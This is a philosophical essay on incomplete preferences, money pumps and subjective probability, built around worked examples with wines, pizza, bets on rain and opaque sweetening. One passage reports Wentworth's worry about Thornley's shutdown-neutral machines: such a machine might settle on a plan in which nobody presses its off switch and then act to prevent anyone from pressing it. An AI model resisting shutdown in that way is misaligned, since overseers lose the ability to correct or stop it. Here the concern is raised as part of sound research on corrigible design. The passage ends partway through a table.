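After giving up the Pinot noir, Clara refuses to pay a dollar to get it back, just as she would if she preferred the Muscadet. Enough such refusals might make her behave like someone with complete preferences. Petersen argues that this does not happen when she knows the structure of her choices, because she was free to pick any acceptable plan at the start. He compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will stop there, but this does not show that it prefers hay to water.

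Surprises can restrict an agent more. If Clara gives up the Pinot noir and only then learns that she can buy it back for a dollar, she can avoid a loss only by refusing, even though she has no preference between the two options. Petersen divides options into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options within a class but none from different classes. He proves that surprises never rule out every option in a class, so the agent can still choose arbitrarily between the options that remain in different classes. Clara will not pay a dollar for a Pinot noir after passing up a free one, but she can still choose between a free Pinot noir and a free Muscadet.

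This proof assumes that comparability is transitive, but for Irene it is not. She can compare law with law at a very high salary, and law at a very high salary with music, but she cannot compare law with music. Her options therefore do not divide into separate classes, and the bound does not apply to her.

The computer scientist John Wentworth made a more basic objection in the discussion of Petersen's article. If the agent picks a plan at the outset and then acts as if she had complete preferences that fit it, her preference gaps have only disappeared sooner. This is harmless for Clara, who only wants to avoid wasting money, but it could matter for Thornley, who hopes to use the gaps to build machines that do not resist being switched off. Wentworth worries that such a machine might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses the off switch, and then try to prevent anyone from pressing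 it.

### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth had once defended preference gaps himself. In *Why Subagents?*, he modelled an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function. The committee accepts a trade only if no member objects. This combines Tomas's way of comparing treatments with the rule about keeping what one has. Since no trade can make any member worse off, nobody can drain the committee's money through a chain of trades, even though it has no single utility function.

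Four years later, Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such a committee would have reason to remove its own gaps. They credit the idea to Nate Soares. In their example, John and David share a pizza and assign these utilities:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

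John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom and be able to swap it for anchovy, or to start with anchovy and be able to swap it for pepperoni. With the vetoes, they always keep what they have, so David's expected utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If both give up their vetoes, they are equally likely to end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and their expected utilities rise to 2.5 and 2. Both would therefore sign a contract to drop the vetoes before they know which pizza they will get. Under the contract, the pair has a complete ranking, which from best to worst is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

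Giving up both vetoes does not always help both John and David. If they start with anchovy three times out of four, David's expected utility falls from 2.5 to 2.25, because he loses anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. If David gives up his veto with probability one third, he and John end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, and the chance of mushroom becomes a chance of pepperoni. David's expected utility is then 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such an improvement is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either. Clara's Pinot noir, the same wine less a dollar, and the Muscadet fit this pattern. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such preferences are unstable, because the agent would do better by committing to more complete ones.

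Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list several assumptions. The subagents must be able to make binding contracts and agree on terms. They must expect the same offers, and their values must not change over time or with new information. They must look ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the present swap when they use their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this combination is odd. It makes more sense if someone else does the planning, such as a designer who chooses the preferences of a short-sighted machine. They also suggest letting the subagents value each pizza partly for what they might later get in exchange for it.

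The assumption about short-sighted vetoes matters most. The contract improves on a committee that considers one swap at a time, which already missed free gains. An agent that chooses whole plans can get the benefit without the contract. In the case with equal chances, the four plans are to accept both swaps, accept only the anchovy, accept only the pepperoni, or refuse both.

| Plan | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
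|---|---|---|
| Accept both swaps | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Refuse both swaps | 2 | 1.5 |

Only the plan to refuse both swaps is worse than another plan on both functions. The other three plans remain unranked, so the agent can avoid the loss and still have preference gaps. Petersen's result about uncertainty supports this conclusion, and he rejects the claim that incomplete preferences lead agents to follow dominated strategies.

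An agent that cannot see ahead might still miss a gain, but it would not know it had, so it would have no reason to change its preferences. A far-sighted designer could change them, though filling the gaps in them does not help in every environment. Suppose a short-sighted Clara must choose between the Pinot noir and the Muscadet. Half the time, choosing the Muscadet would let her exchange it for a discounted Pinot noir, and the other half, choosing the Pinot noir would let her exchange it for a discounted Muscadet. She misses a bargain half the time whether she always starts with the same wine or tosses a coin. A designer who wanted her to miss fewer bargains would need to know that one of these exchanges was more common than the other, or teach her to look ahead.

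## A bet on rain: the case for subjective probability

Arguments about sure losses apply to beliefs as well as to preferences. Suppose Ann gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.3. Neth (2023) uses this example in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* to ask what such a claim could mean. Subjectivists take it to be a claim about Ann rather than about how often it rains. Tomorrow happens only once, so the 30% can't be a

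proportion of tomorrows. It might be the proportion of days like tomorrow on which it rains, but that proportion depends on which days count as similar, such as all October days or only those that follow a red dawn.

One way to find Ann's probability of rain is to ask her about a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise. If she is indifferent between the ticket and 30 cents, her probability is 0.3. Neth distinguishes two ways to understand this test. Constructivists hold that having that probability just means having certain preferences about bets. Realists hold that Ann has a degree of belief anyway, and that her preferences are a way to measure it.

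Money is a poor measure of belief, however. If Ann has 30 cents and needs a dollar for the last bus home, she might spend it all on a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, even if she thinks rain is very unlikely.

### Ramsey's measure

Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926 by measuring the prizes in utility instead of money. His method needs a best, a middle and a worst outcome. Suppose Ann's utilities are 90 for dinner at a restaurant, 41 for a pizza and 20 for a sandwich. She is indifferent between the pizza for certain and a bet that gives her the dinner if it rains and the sandwich if it doesn't. If she maximises expected utility, the two must have the same expected utility, so with p as her probability of rain,

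41 = p × 90 + (1 − p) × 20.

This gives p = 21/70 = 0.3. In general, if b, m and w are the best, middle and worst outcomes and E is the event,

P(E) = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)).

Her probability equals the utility difference between the worst and middle outcomes divided by the difference between the worst and best, so it doesn't depend on the utility scale's arbitrary zero and unit.

The method needs utilities, which von Neumann and Morgenstern find using lotteries with stated odds. Ramsey could not start from stated odds without assuming what he wanted to measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, he started instead from an "ethically neutral" proposition, roughly one whose truth does not matter to the agent in itself. Suppose Ann doesn't care how a coin lands, and is indifferent between "dinner if heads, sandwich if tails" and "sandwich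 if heads, dinner if tails". She must then consider heads and tails equally likely, or she would want the dinner on the likelier side. An outcome she ranks equal to either bet has a utility halfway between those of the sandwich and the dinner, at 55. Further halvings fill in the rest of the scale.

In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott describes Ramsey's theorem as a somewhat incomplete sketch and offers a new one that does not rely on ethically neutral propositions. A more practical difficulty is that each prize must be worth the same to Ann in any weather. If the restaurant has only outdoor tables, she will value the dinner less when it rains, and the method will make her seem less confident of rain than she is.

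In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note from 1929, Ramsey himself stopped reading subjective probability psychologically and instead took it to be a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

### Sixty cents on rain and sixty on no rain

Nothing so far shows that Ann's numbers for different events must satisfy the probability axioms. These axioms require that no event has a negative probability, that an event certain to happen has probability 1, and that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The Dutch book argument, which goes back to Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, defends the axioms by showing that anyone who violates them can face a sure loss.

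Suppose Ben believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it won't. He therefore buys two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't.

| Ben's gain or loss in cents | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain | +40 | −60 |
| Ticket on no rain | −60 | +40 |
| Both tickets | −20 | −20 |

He has paid $1.20 for a guaranteed dollar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* has a milder case, in which degrees of belief of 0.51 in each lead to a loss of only two cents. But the bookmaker can raise the stakes, and with $10,000 tickets the same beliefs would cost $200.

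If Ben's two degrees of belief were each 0.4 instead, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from him. Ben would receive 80 cents and owe a dollar. To exploit a violation of additivity, the bookmaker needs three bets. Suppose Ben gives a probability of 0.2 to rain that starts in the morning, 0.2 to rain that starts later in the day, and only 0.3 to rain at any time. He buys the first two tickets for 20 cents each and sells the third for 30 cents. If it rains, he wins a dollar on one ticket and owes a dollar on another. If it doesn't, no ticket pays. He loses ten cents either way.

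Someone who obeys the axioms is safe from such losses. If Ann uses her probabilities as prices, every bet she makes has an expected gain of zero, and so does any finite package of them. A package that lost money in every state would have a negative expected gain, so no such package exists.

### Do people have to buy and sell at one price?

An objection is that most people ask more for a ticket than they would pay for it. Ann might pay at most 20 cents for a ticket on rain but refuse to sell one for less than 45.

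Ben only buys, so he would lose on his two 60-cent tickets even if his selling prices differed from his buying prices. A person with separate prices still loses for certain if her buying prices for rain and no rain add up to more than a dollar, or if her selling prices add up to less than a dollar. Ann can easily avoid both mistakes. Suppose she would pay 55 cents for a ticket on no rain and sell one for 80. Her buying prices then add up to 75 cents and her selling prices to $1.25, so nobody can make a certain profit from her, even though no single probability matches her prices.

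De Finetti's answer was to remove the option of staying out. Ann must name one price, and someone else then decides whether she buys or sells at it, so she may have to buy at too high a price or sell at too low a one. This is a good answer if the difference between her two prices comes from haggling or a dislike of gambling. It is less convincing if she has no view about whether 25 or 40 cents is the fairer price. She will then name a number only because the rules require one, and we learn no more about her beliefs from it than we learned about Nora's preferences from her trip to the museum.

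The argument also needs a way to get from the prices of single bets to the price of a package. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) adds a "Package Principle" to the claim that an agent with credence p ought to pay pS for a bet with stake S. The principle says that she ought to pay the sum of the separate prices for several bets together. Schwarz doubts that an agent who cares about the net result of all her transactions has to obey it. Once Ben has the first ticket, he can see that the second would guarantee him a loss, and refuse it. In another of Schwarz's examples, someone has already placed a large bet that she will buy no more bets that day. She may then refuse every further ticket at any price, whatever she believes about the weather.

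A common reply is that the loss only illustrates a mistake in Ben's valuations. Two tickets that together always pay a dollar are worth a dollar, and he values them at $1.20. But he makes this mistake only if he values the pair by adding up his separate prices, which is the principle in dispute. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) raises a more general objection. For bad bets to discredit the beliefs behind them, belief and betting must be connected so strongly that Ben's beliefs do not plausibly commit him to those bets.

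The Dutch book argument makes a reasonable case that definite betting prices should obey the probability axioms, but it doesn't show that every belief has a definite price.

### The same prize on different events

Savage compared probabilities without using prices, by asking which of two events the agent would rather bet on for the same prize. If Ann prefers dinner to a sandwich, and prefers "dinner if it rains, sandwich otherwise" to "dinner if it snows, sandwich otherwise", she considers rain more likely than snow. The exact utilities don't matter.

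We can get a number from such comparisons by comparing rain with events that Ann considers equally likely. Three coin tosses have eight possible sequences of heads and tails, and she may be indifferent about which one she bets on. Suppose she would rather have the dinner depend on rain than on any two of these sequences, but would rather have it depend on any three than on rain. Her probability of rain is then between 2/8 and 3/8, and using more tosses narrows the range.

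| Tosses | Sequences | Rain is at least as likely as | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2 of them | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 64 | 19 of them | 0.297 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 307 of them | 0.2998 | 0.3008 |

Given n equally likely cells, let k(E, n) be the largest number of them that, taken together, Ann considers no more likely than E. Then P(E) is the limit of k(E, n)/n as n grows. Neth compares this to finding the area of a shape by laying finer and finer grids over it and counting the squares inside.

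The procedure resembles Laplace's classical definition of probability, under which the probability of rolling a double one with two dice is 1/36 because it is one of 36 "equally possible" cases. Critics complained that "equally possible" could only mean "equally probable", which makes the definition circular. Here, "equally likely" means that Ann is indifferent about which case to bet on, so this definition is not circular.

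Savage's axioms guarantee that comparisons of this kind are always available and consistent. Under one of them, the sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same results when an event doesn't happen, the preference between them depends only on their results when it does. Together, the axioms also imply that the agent maximises expected utility, with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit.

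### Learning from frequencies

Probabilities can describe people and still be learned by counting. Suppose Ann records whether it rains on the days after her barometer falls sharply. De Finetti showed how she can use these records to set her probability of rain on such days without assuming that there is an objective chance to estimate.

His key concept was exchangeability. Ann's beliefs about a series of days are exchangeable if the probability she gives to any particular pattern of rainy and dry days depends only on how many of the days are rainy, not on their order. She would then consider rain on the first day and not the second exactly as likely as the reverse. De Finetti proved that if she regards an unlimited series of days in this way, then there is a distribution μ over numbers θ between 0 and 1 such that, for any particular pattern with k rainy days out of n,

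P(pattern) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ).

This is how she would reason if there were a fixed but unknown chance of rain, θ, and μ were her prior for it, but she doesn't have to believe in such a chance. Her opinions about rainy and dry days are the only probabilities involved, and θ is a convenient way of summarising them.

Suppose Ann's beliefs fit a prior that gives probability 0.75 to a chance of 0.2 and probability 0.25 to a chance of 0.6. Her probability of rain on the first day is

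0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3.

It rains. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the higher chance is now its prior probability times the probability it gave to rain, divided by the total probability of rain:

(0.25 × 0.6) / 0.3 = 0.5.

The two chances are now equally probable, so her probability of rain on the next such day is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. If that day is dry, her probability for the day after falls to one third. It would also be one third if the dry day had come first, because with exchangeable beliefs only the numbers of rainy and dry days matter.

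Exchangeability is itself a judgement, and Ann may have reason to reject it. If she thinks wet days come in clusters, a rainy Monday should affect her opinion of Tuesday more than her opinion of a day next month. The theorem explains why people with exchangeable beliefs learn from frequencies, but it does not show that anyone should have such beliefs.

Subjectivists conclude that all uncertainty about the world should take the form of subjective probability, however little the person knows. In a preface from 1974, part of which appears in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, de Finetti wrote that it makes no difference whether the uncertainty concerns the future, a past event that nobody noticed, or a calculation that one could do but can't be bothered with. On this view, the odds of a coin toss are special only in that almost everyone agrees on them. (Later sections return to the evidence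 that people avoid unknown odds and to states that nobody has thought of.)

### Are priors arbitrary?

The main objection is that coherence is far too weak a requirement. The probability axioms allow Ann to begin with a probability of 0.3 for rain, but they also allow 0.03 or 0.97. One traditional remedy is to give every possibility the same probability, but the answer then depends on how one lists them. "Rain" gets one half if the alternative is "no rain", and one third if the alternatives are "snow" and "dry".

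Subjectivists reply that evidence will eventually outweigh the differences between priors. Suppose Priya starts as if she had already seen rain on three days out of ten, and Leo as if he had seen rain on eight out of ten. Their priors are beta distributions, a standard family for an unknown chance. The table gives Priya's, Leo's and Ann's probabilities of rain on the next day if it rains on exactly 40% of the days they observe.

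| Days observed | Rainy days | Priya | Leo | Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Priya's and Leo's initial probabilities differ by 0.5, but after updating they almost agree. Ann starts with the same probability as Priya but ends up far from the observed frequency. Her prior allowed only for a chance of 0.2 or 0.6, and updating can never raise a probability of zero. Since 0.6 fits the data slightly better than 0.2, she becomes almost certain that the chance is 0.6.

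Convergence therefore depends on people having compatible views about what is possible. It can also be slow. If Leo had started as if he had seen 800,000 rainy days out of a million, he would still put the probability of rain at almost 0.8 after a thousand days. That prior would be just as coherent. Ann also has to decide whether to take an umbrella tomorrow, and she can't wait for their probabilities to converge.

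Many of the convergence theorems also depend on countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to infinite lists of mutually exclusive events. Neth points out that de Finetti and Savage, the two founders of the modern subjective theory, held that rationality requires only finite additivity. A subjectivist who relies on those theorems therefore has to require more of a rational agent than de Finetti and Savage did.

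The reply from convergence is good enough when people are reasonably open-minded and share plenty of data. In other cases, subjectivists have to accept that two rational people with the same evidence may disagree. Many do accept this, and add that defenders of a rival theory would need to say which prior is correct.

### Probability without complete preferences

A more serious problem for agents with partial orderings is that the classical derivations assume complete preferences. Ramsey's method places all outcomes on one utility scale, and Savage's first axiom requires complete preferences over all acts. Irene cannot rank law against music, so neither derivation applies to her, but it would be strange to conclude that she has no definite opinion about rain.

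Neth thinks the same about people who depart from expected utility in other ways. In the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These preferences can't both maximize expected utility. With u(nothing) = 0, the first requires 0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires the reverse.

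Neth also cites an experiment by Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete in which most subjects chose the second of these lotteries:

- a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96
- a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96

The first lottery stochastically dominates the second. For every sum of money, it offers at least as high a chance of winning that much or more, and for some sums a higher chance. Choosing the second looks like a plain mistake, but people who choose it presumably still have opinions about how likely events are.

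Neth's theorem covers all of these people because it concerns only bets of the kind Savage used to compare events. Such a bet, which Neth calls a test act, gives an outcome b if some event happens and an outcome w if it doesn't, where the agent strictly prefers b to w. The theorem has six axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | Who would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome Independence | The event she prefers to bet on does not depend on which pair of prizes is at stake. | Someone who would rather bet one dollar on rain than on snow, but two dollars on snow than on rain |
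| Non-Degeneracy | She strictly prefers some outcome to another. | A monk who is indifferent between all outcomes |
| Restricted Ordering | For any fixed pair of prizes, her preferences over test acts are complete and transitive. | Someone with no opinion about which of two events is more likely |
| Certain Prize | The better prize for certain is at least as good as a bet on it, and the bet is at least as good as the worse prize for certain. | A gambler who enjoys the thrill of a risk |
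| Alternative Prize | Adding the same new way of winning to two bets does not affect which one she strictly prefers. | Someone whose degrees of belief do not add up |
| Event Richness | If she considers X more likely than Z, she can divide the possibilities so finely that X remains more likely than Z combined with any one piece. | Someone who recognises only finitely many states |

Alternative Prize corresponds to the addition rule. If Ann would rather bet on rain than on snow, she should still prefer the bet that includes rain when both bets also win on a dry, windy day. The added event must not overlap with rain or snow.

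The first five axioms hold if and only if Ann's comparisons of events form what de Finetti called a qualitative probability. This means that the comparisons are complete and transitive, that no event is more likely than a certain one or less likely than an impossible one, that a certain event is more likely than an impossible one, and that adding to two events a third that overlaps neither preserves their order. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 that these conditions do not guarantee a matching probability function. With the sixth axiom, Event Richness, there is exactly one finitely additive probability function that gives X at least as high a number as Z if and only if Ann considers X at least as likely as Z. The last part of the proof is Savage's procedure of comparing an event with ever finer sets of equally likely ones. A further continuity axiom makes the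 function countably additive.

Savage defended Event Richness by appealing to coin tosses. If Ann considers rain more likely than snow, she can imagine enough tosses that she still considers rain more likely than "snow, or any particular sequence of heads and tails". But the axiom is demanding, because it requires infinitely many states. If there were finitely many, then among the events Ann considers more likely than an impossible one, there would be a least likely event. Event Richness would let her divide the possibilities into pieces that are all less likely than this event. Each piece would then be as unlikely as an impossible event, so the pieces could not add up to a certainty.

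These two axioms state conditions under which preferences reveal a probability. Neth does not claim that rationality requires such a rich set of events, or that the monk has no beliefs about the weather. Neth suggests that comparisons of likelihood are psychologically real and that the numbers only represent them. On this view, someone who has never imagined a thousand coin tosses can still consider rain more likely than snow, but her comparisons may not determine a unique probability.

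The theorem also helps with a puzzle about advice. If we can find Ann's probabilities only by assuming that she already maximises expected utility, then advising her to maximise it is pointless. Neth's method needs only her preferences among simple bets. Suppose a marble will come from an urn of red, yellow and black ones, and Ann would rather win a dollar on red than on black. We can then advise her about two more complex bets. Both pay two dollars on yellow, but the first pays one dollar on red and the second pays one dollar on black. She should prefer the first, because it stochastically dominates the second. This advice is not pointless, since the axioms allow her to have no preference between the two, or even to prefer the second.

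### Which comparisons must still be complete

Restricted Ordering requires Ann to compare any two test acts with the same pair of prizes, for every pair where she strictly prefers one prize to the other. For example, she must be able to rank "dinner if it rains, sandwich otherwise" against "dinner if E happens, sandwich otherwise" for every event E in the domain, including every combination of sequences from a thousand coin tosses.

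The theorem requires her to rank only one pair of outcomes strictly. She may consider all other pairs incomparable, and she needs no preference between bets with different prizes, such as dinner if it rains and a concert if a coin lands heads, or between acts with three or more outcomes. Irene, for example, prefers law with the $1,000 raise to law without it, so we can ask whether she would rather have the raise depend on rain or on a coin toss. Her answers can fix her probability of rain without her having to compare law and music.

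A small change in wording would bring completeness back. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, list a version of Savage's axioms in which the first axiom also concerns two-prize bets, but requires the agent to compare them for any two outcomes, whether or not she already prefers one of them. If one of the events is certain and the other impossible, the two bets are just the two outcomes, so Irene would have to rank law against music. Neth avoids this by applying the requirement only to pairs of outcomes that the agent already ranks strictly.

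So the theorem allows nearly any gap in an agent's values but requires her judgements of likelihood to be complete. This is a weaker requirement than Savage's, and it is the right one for Irene, whose difficulty is with careers, not the weather. But the theorem assumes the very point disputed by someone who doubts that every uncertainty deserves a single number. Neth gives the example of a person with no opinion about whether life on Mars is more likely than rain tomorrow, and places such people outside the scope of the project.

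The small improvement argument also works here. Suppose Ann has no opinion on whether the Mars event or rain is more likely either. We then replace rain with a slightly more likely event: it rains or a coin lands heads ten times in a row. If she still has no opinion, she did not consider the original two events equally likely.

A subjectivist can answer that the two cases differ because Irene has several values and no rate at which to trade them, whereas we compare events on only one dimension, how likely they are. But we also compare careers on a single dimension if we call it "how good they are". Ann's evidence about Mars comes from geology and chemistry, and her evidence about rain comes from a barometer. She may have no more idea how to weigh these against each other than Irene has how to weigh salary against music.

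## Two closed boxes: unranked outcomes under a single probability

When Clara could see the wines, she discarded the dominated one and chose among the rest. It is less obvious what she should do when she knows only how likely she is to get each wine.

Suppose the shopkeeper gives Clara a present. He tosses a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the Pinot noir and which the Muscadet, then adds a dollar to the left box. Clara sees the dollar go in but does not see the wines. She may take one box.

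| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Pinot noir and a dollar | Muscadet |
| Tails | Muscadet and a dollar | Pinot noir |

This is a version of a case that Caspar Hare described in *Take the sugar* (2010). It requires two prizes that the agent cannot rank, and a bonus that improves either prize, but not enough for the agent to prefer it to the other. Philosophers call such cases "opaque sweetening".

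Clara has narrowed her set of utility functions to two weighted sums of her scores. One gives a weight of 0.6 to taste, and the other gives that weight to how well the wine goes with trout. In each sum, the two remaining values get 0.2 each. A dollar is worth half a point on price, so it adds 0.1 to both sums.

| | Sum favouring taste | Sum favouring fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pinot noir | 7.0 | 5.4 |
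| Muscadet | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Left box | 0.5 × 7.1 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 6.3 | 0.5 × 5.5 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 6.5 |
| Right box | 0.5 × 5.4 + 0.5 × 7.0 = 6.2 | 0.5 × 7.4 + 0.5 × 5.4 = 6.4 |

The left box has a higher expected value under both functions, so by the rule Tomas used for his treatments, Clara strictly prefers it. But if the coin landed heads, she is comparing the Pinot noir with the dollar, which scores 7.1 and 5.5, to the Muscadet, which scores 5.4 and 7.4, so she cannot rank them. If it landed tails, she cannot rank the Muscadet with the dollar against the Pinot noir either. She therefore prefers the left box even though she knows she has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, however the coin landed.

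### May she leave the dollar?

Clara may certainly take the left box. The dispute is about whether she may also take the right one.

Hare offers two arguments that she may take the right box. First, if she looked inside the boxes, she would have no preference between them, and it seems reasonable to defer to a better-informed version of herself. Second, she already knows that she has no preference between the contents. Bales and colleagues turn the second argument into a principle they call Competitiveness. Under this principle, an option is permissible if in every state its outcome is no worse than the outcome of any alternative. (They assume that the choice does not affect which state obtains.) Miriam Schoenfield defended a similar principle in 2014. She objected that a rule requiring the left box makes people act in ways they are certain will not improve value, and accused its supporters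 of fetishizing expected value.

On the other side, the dollar is a reason to take the left box, and Clara knows of no reason to take the right one. Hare also compares the case with a simpler one, in which there is a single box, a coin toss determined which wine is in it, and Clara can take it with or without a dollar. She should obviously take the dollar. In both cases, the option with the dollar gives her an equal chance of either wine plus a dollar, and the option without it gives her an equal chance of either wine alone. If only the chances of the outcomes matter, she must take the left box in the original case as well.

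Hare leans towards this view and develops it into a theory called prospectism. An option is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent way of completing the agent's preferences. Every completion ranks each wine with the dollar above the same wine without it, so the right box does not have the highest expected utility on any of them.

Bales and colleagues reply that a dollar is not always a reason to choose the option that includes it. In their example, your house has burnt down with all your clothes, and a charity offers you one of two boxes. A coin toss determines which box gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets one for a casual clothes shop. The right-hand box also contains a dollar, and if the coin lands heads, the charity adds a suit to each box.

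| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | casual voucher and a suit | suit voucher, a suit and a dollar |
| Tails | suit voucher | casual voucher and a dollar |

You cannot rank the vouchers on their own, but you would much rather have the casual voucher and a suit than any outcome that includes the suit voucher. Both boxes give you the same chance of each voucher and the same chance of a suit. You should take the left box, even though only the right one has a dollar.

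This refutes the simple argument from the dollar, but it does not refute the argument from chances, because the charity's boxes offer different combinations of goods, whereas Clara's offer the same two wines with the same probabilities.

Bales and colleagues also argue that the single box is a misleading comparison. With one box, Clara should take the dollar however likely each wine is. With two boxes, prospectism requires her to take the left one only if the odds are nearly even, which on her two functions means that its probability of containing the Pinot noir is between about 0.47 and 0.52. If the shopkeeper had rolled a die and put the Pinot noir in the left box only on a six, the left box would score about 5.8 and 7.2 on those functions and the right box about 6.7 and 5.7, so Clara could not rank them.

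They are probably right that people want the dollar in the simpler case because it improves the result in every state. But the narrow range is not a defect, because choosing a box becomes more like choosing a wine as the odds move away from even, and a dollar doesn't settle Clara's choice of wine.

### The same chances of something better

Ralf Bader argues in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that stochastic dominance should decide such cases, even though some outcomes are unranked. The test is the same as for money prizes, except that we compare the chances of getting something at least as good as each outcome, rather than the chances of getting at least each sum.

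Each of Clara's boxes has a 0.5 probability of yielding something at least as good as the plain Pinot noir, and the same holds for the plain Muscadet. The probability of getting something at least as good as the Pinot noir with a dollar is 0.5 for the left box and zero for the right, and the same holds for the Muscadet with a dollar. The left box therefore dominates. This reasoning doesn't use expected values, so Schoenfield's charge of fetishizing them does not apply.

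We can also reach this verdict by imagining that the left box held the Muscadet with the dollar on heads and the Pinot noir with the dollar on tails. It would then be better than the right box in both states. If Clara doesn't care which side of the coin brings which wine, the actual left box is just as good as the imagined one, and so better than the right box.

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) argues that she should not care. The argument adds a bottle of vinegar that is worse than both wines in every respect. It would be odd to prefer "Pinot noir on heads, vinegar on tails" to the reverse, since the coin is fair and the prizes are easy to rank. The same goes for the Muscadet and the vinegar. The next step uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

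| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pinot noir | Muscadet | vinegar |
| 2 | vinegar | Muscadet | Pinot noir |
| 3 | Muscadet | vinegar | Pinot noir |
| 4 | Muscadet | Pinot noir | vinegar |

Gambles 1 and 2 agree in state 2, so by the sure-thing principle Clara can ignore that state. In the other two states they only swap the Pinot noir and the vinegar, so she is indifferent between them. She is also indifferent between gambles 2 and 3, which swap only the Muscadet and the vinegar, and between gambles 3 and 4, which swap only the vinegar and the Pinot noir. By transitivity she is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. These agree in state 3 and swap the two wines in the other states, so by the sure-thing principle again she is indifferent about which wine she gets in which state.

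Anyone who thinks Clara may leave the dollar must therefore reject transitivity or the sure-thing principle, or say that she may care whether heads brings wine or vinegar. Critics object to the sure-thing principle because people with the Allais preferences violate it, but those preferences concern attitudes to risk, which don't seem to be involved here.

Francis and Gustafsson also argue against deferring to a better-informed self. Suppose both boxes contain a Muscadet and a coin toss has determined which one also contains a dollar. Clara knows that after looking she would not be indifferent between the boxes, yet she should be indifferent now. So she cannot adopt every attitude she knows she would have with more information. Someone who defends the right box needs to explain why Clara may adopt a lack of preference but not a lack of indifference.

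A stronger principle related to Competitiveness requires Clara to prefer an option that is better in some state and worse in none. Bales and colleagues find this plausible, although their case against prospectism doesn't need it. Francis and Gustafsson show, again with equally likely states, that such a principle leads to a cycle of preferences.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
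| A | Pinot noir and a dollar | Muscadet | Pinot noir |
| B | Pinot noir | Pinot noir and a dollar | Muscadet |
| C | Muscadet | Pinot noir | Pinot noir and a dollar |

Gamble A is better than B in state 1 and unranked against it in the other two states, so the principle favours A. For the same reason, it favours B over C and C over A. But all three gambles offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

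Perhaps the best reply to Schoenfield is to compare the boxes on each thing Clara cares about. On heads, the wine in the right box goes better with trout by four points, and on tails the left box has the same advantage. The boxes are also even on taste. On price, the left box averages 5 and the right box 4.5. Clara's own values therefore give her a reason to prefer the left box, and none of them, taken over both states, favours the right one. Francis and Gustafsson reason this way about a choice between gambles on becoming a lawyer or a poet, with a $1 raise.

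### Marbles and matchsticks

By the same reasoning, a gamble can be worth taking even when the agent prefers none of its possible prizes to what she already has. In Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2024), Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. Within the range that matters here, each additional marble is worth as much to her as the one before, and the same is true of matchsticks. She neither likes nor dislikes risk. She cannot rank keeping her present collection against trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or against trading two matchsticks for four marbles. Lederman offers her a fair coin toss between these two trades and calls it the Hard Game.

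On average, the game brings her one marble and one matchstick. Suppose she has two utility functions, both of which assign zero to her present collection. On one, a marble is worth three matchsticks, and on the other, a matchstick is worth three marbles.

| Utility function | Four matchsticks for two marbles | Four marbles for two matchsticks | Expected utility of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matchsticks + 3 × marbles | −2 | 10 | 4 |
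| 3 × matchsticks + marbles | 10 | −2 | 4 |
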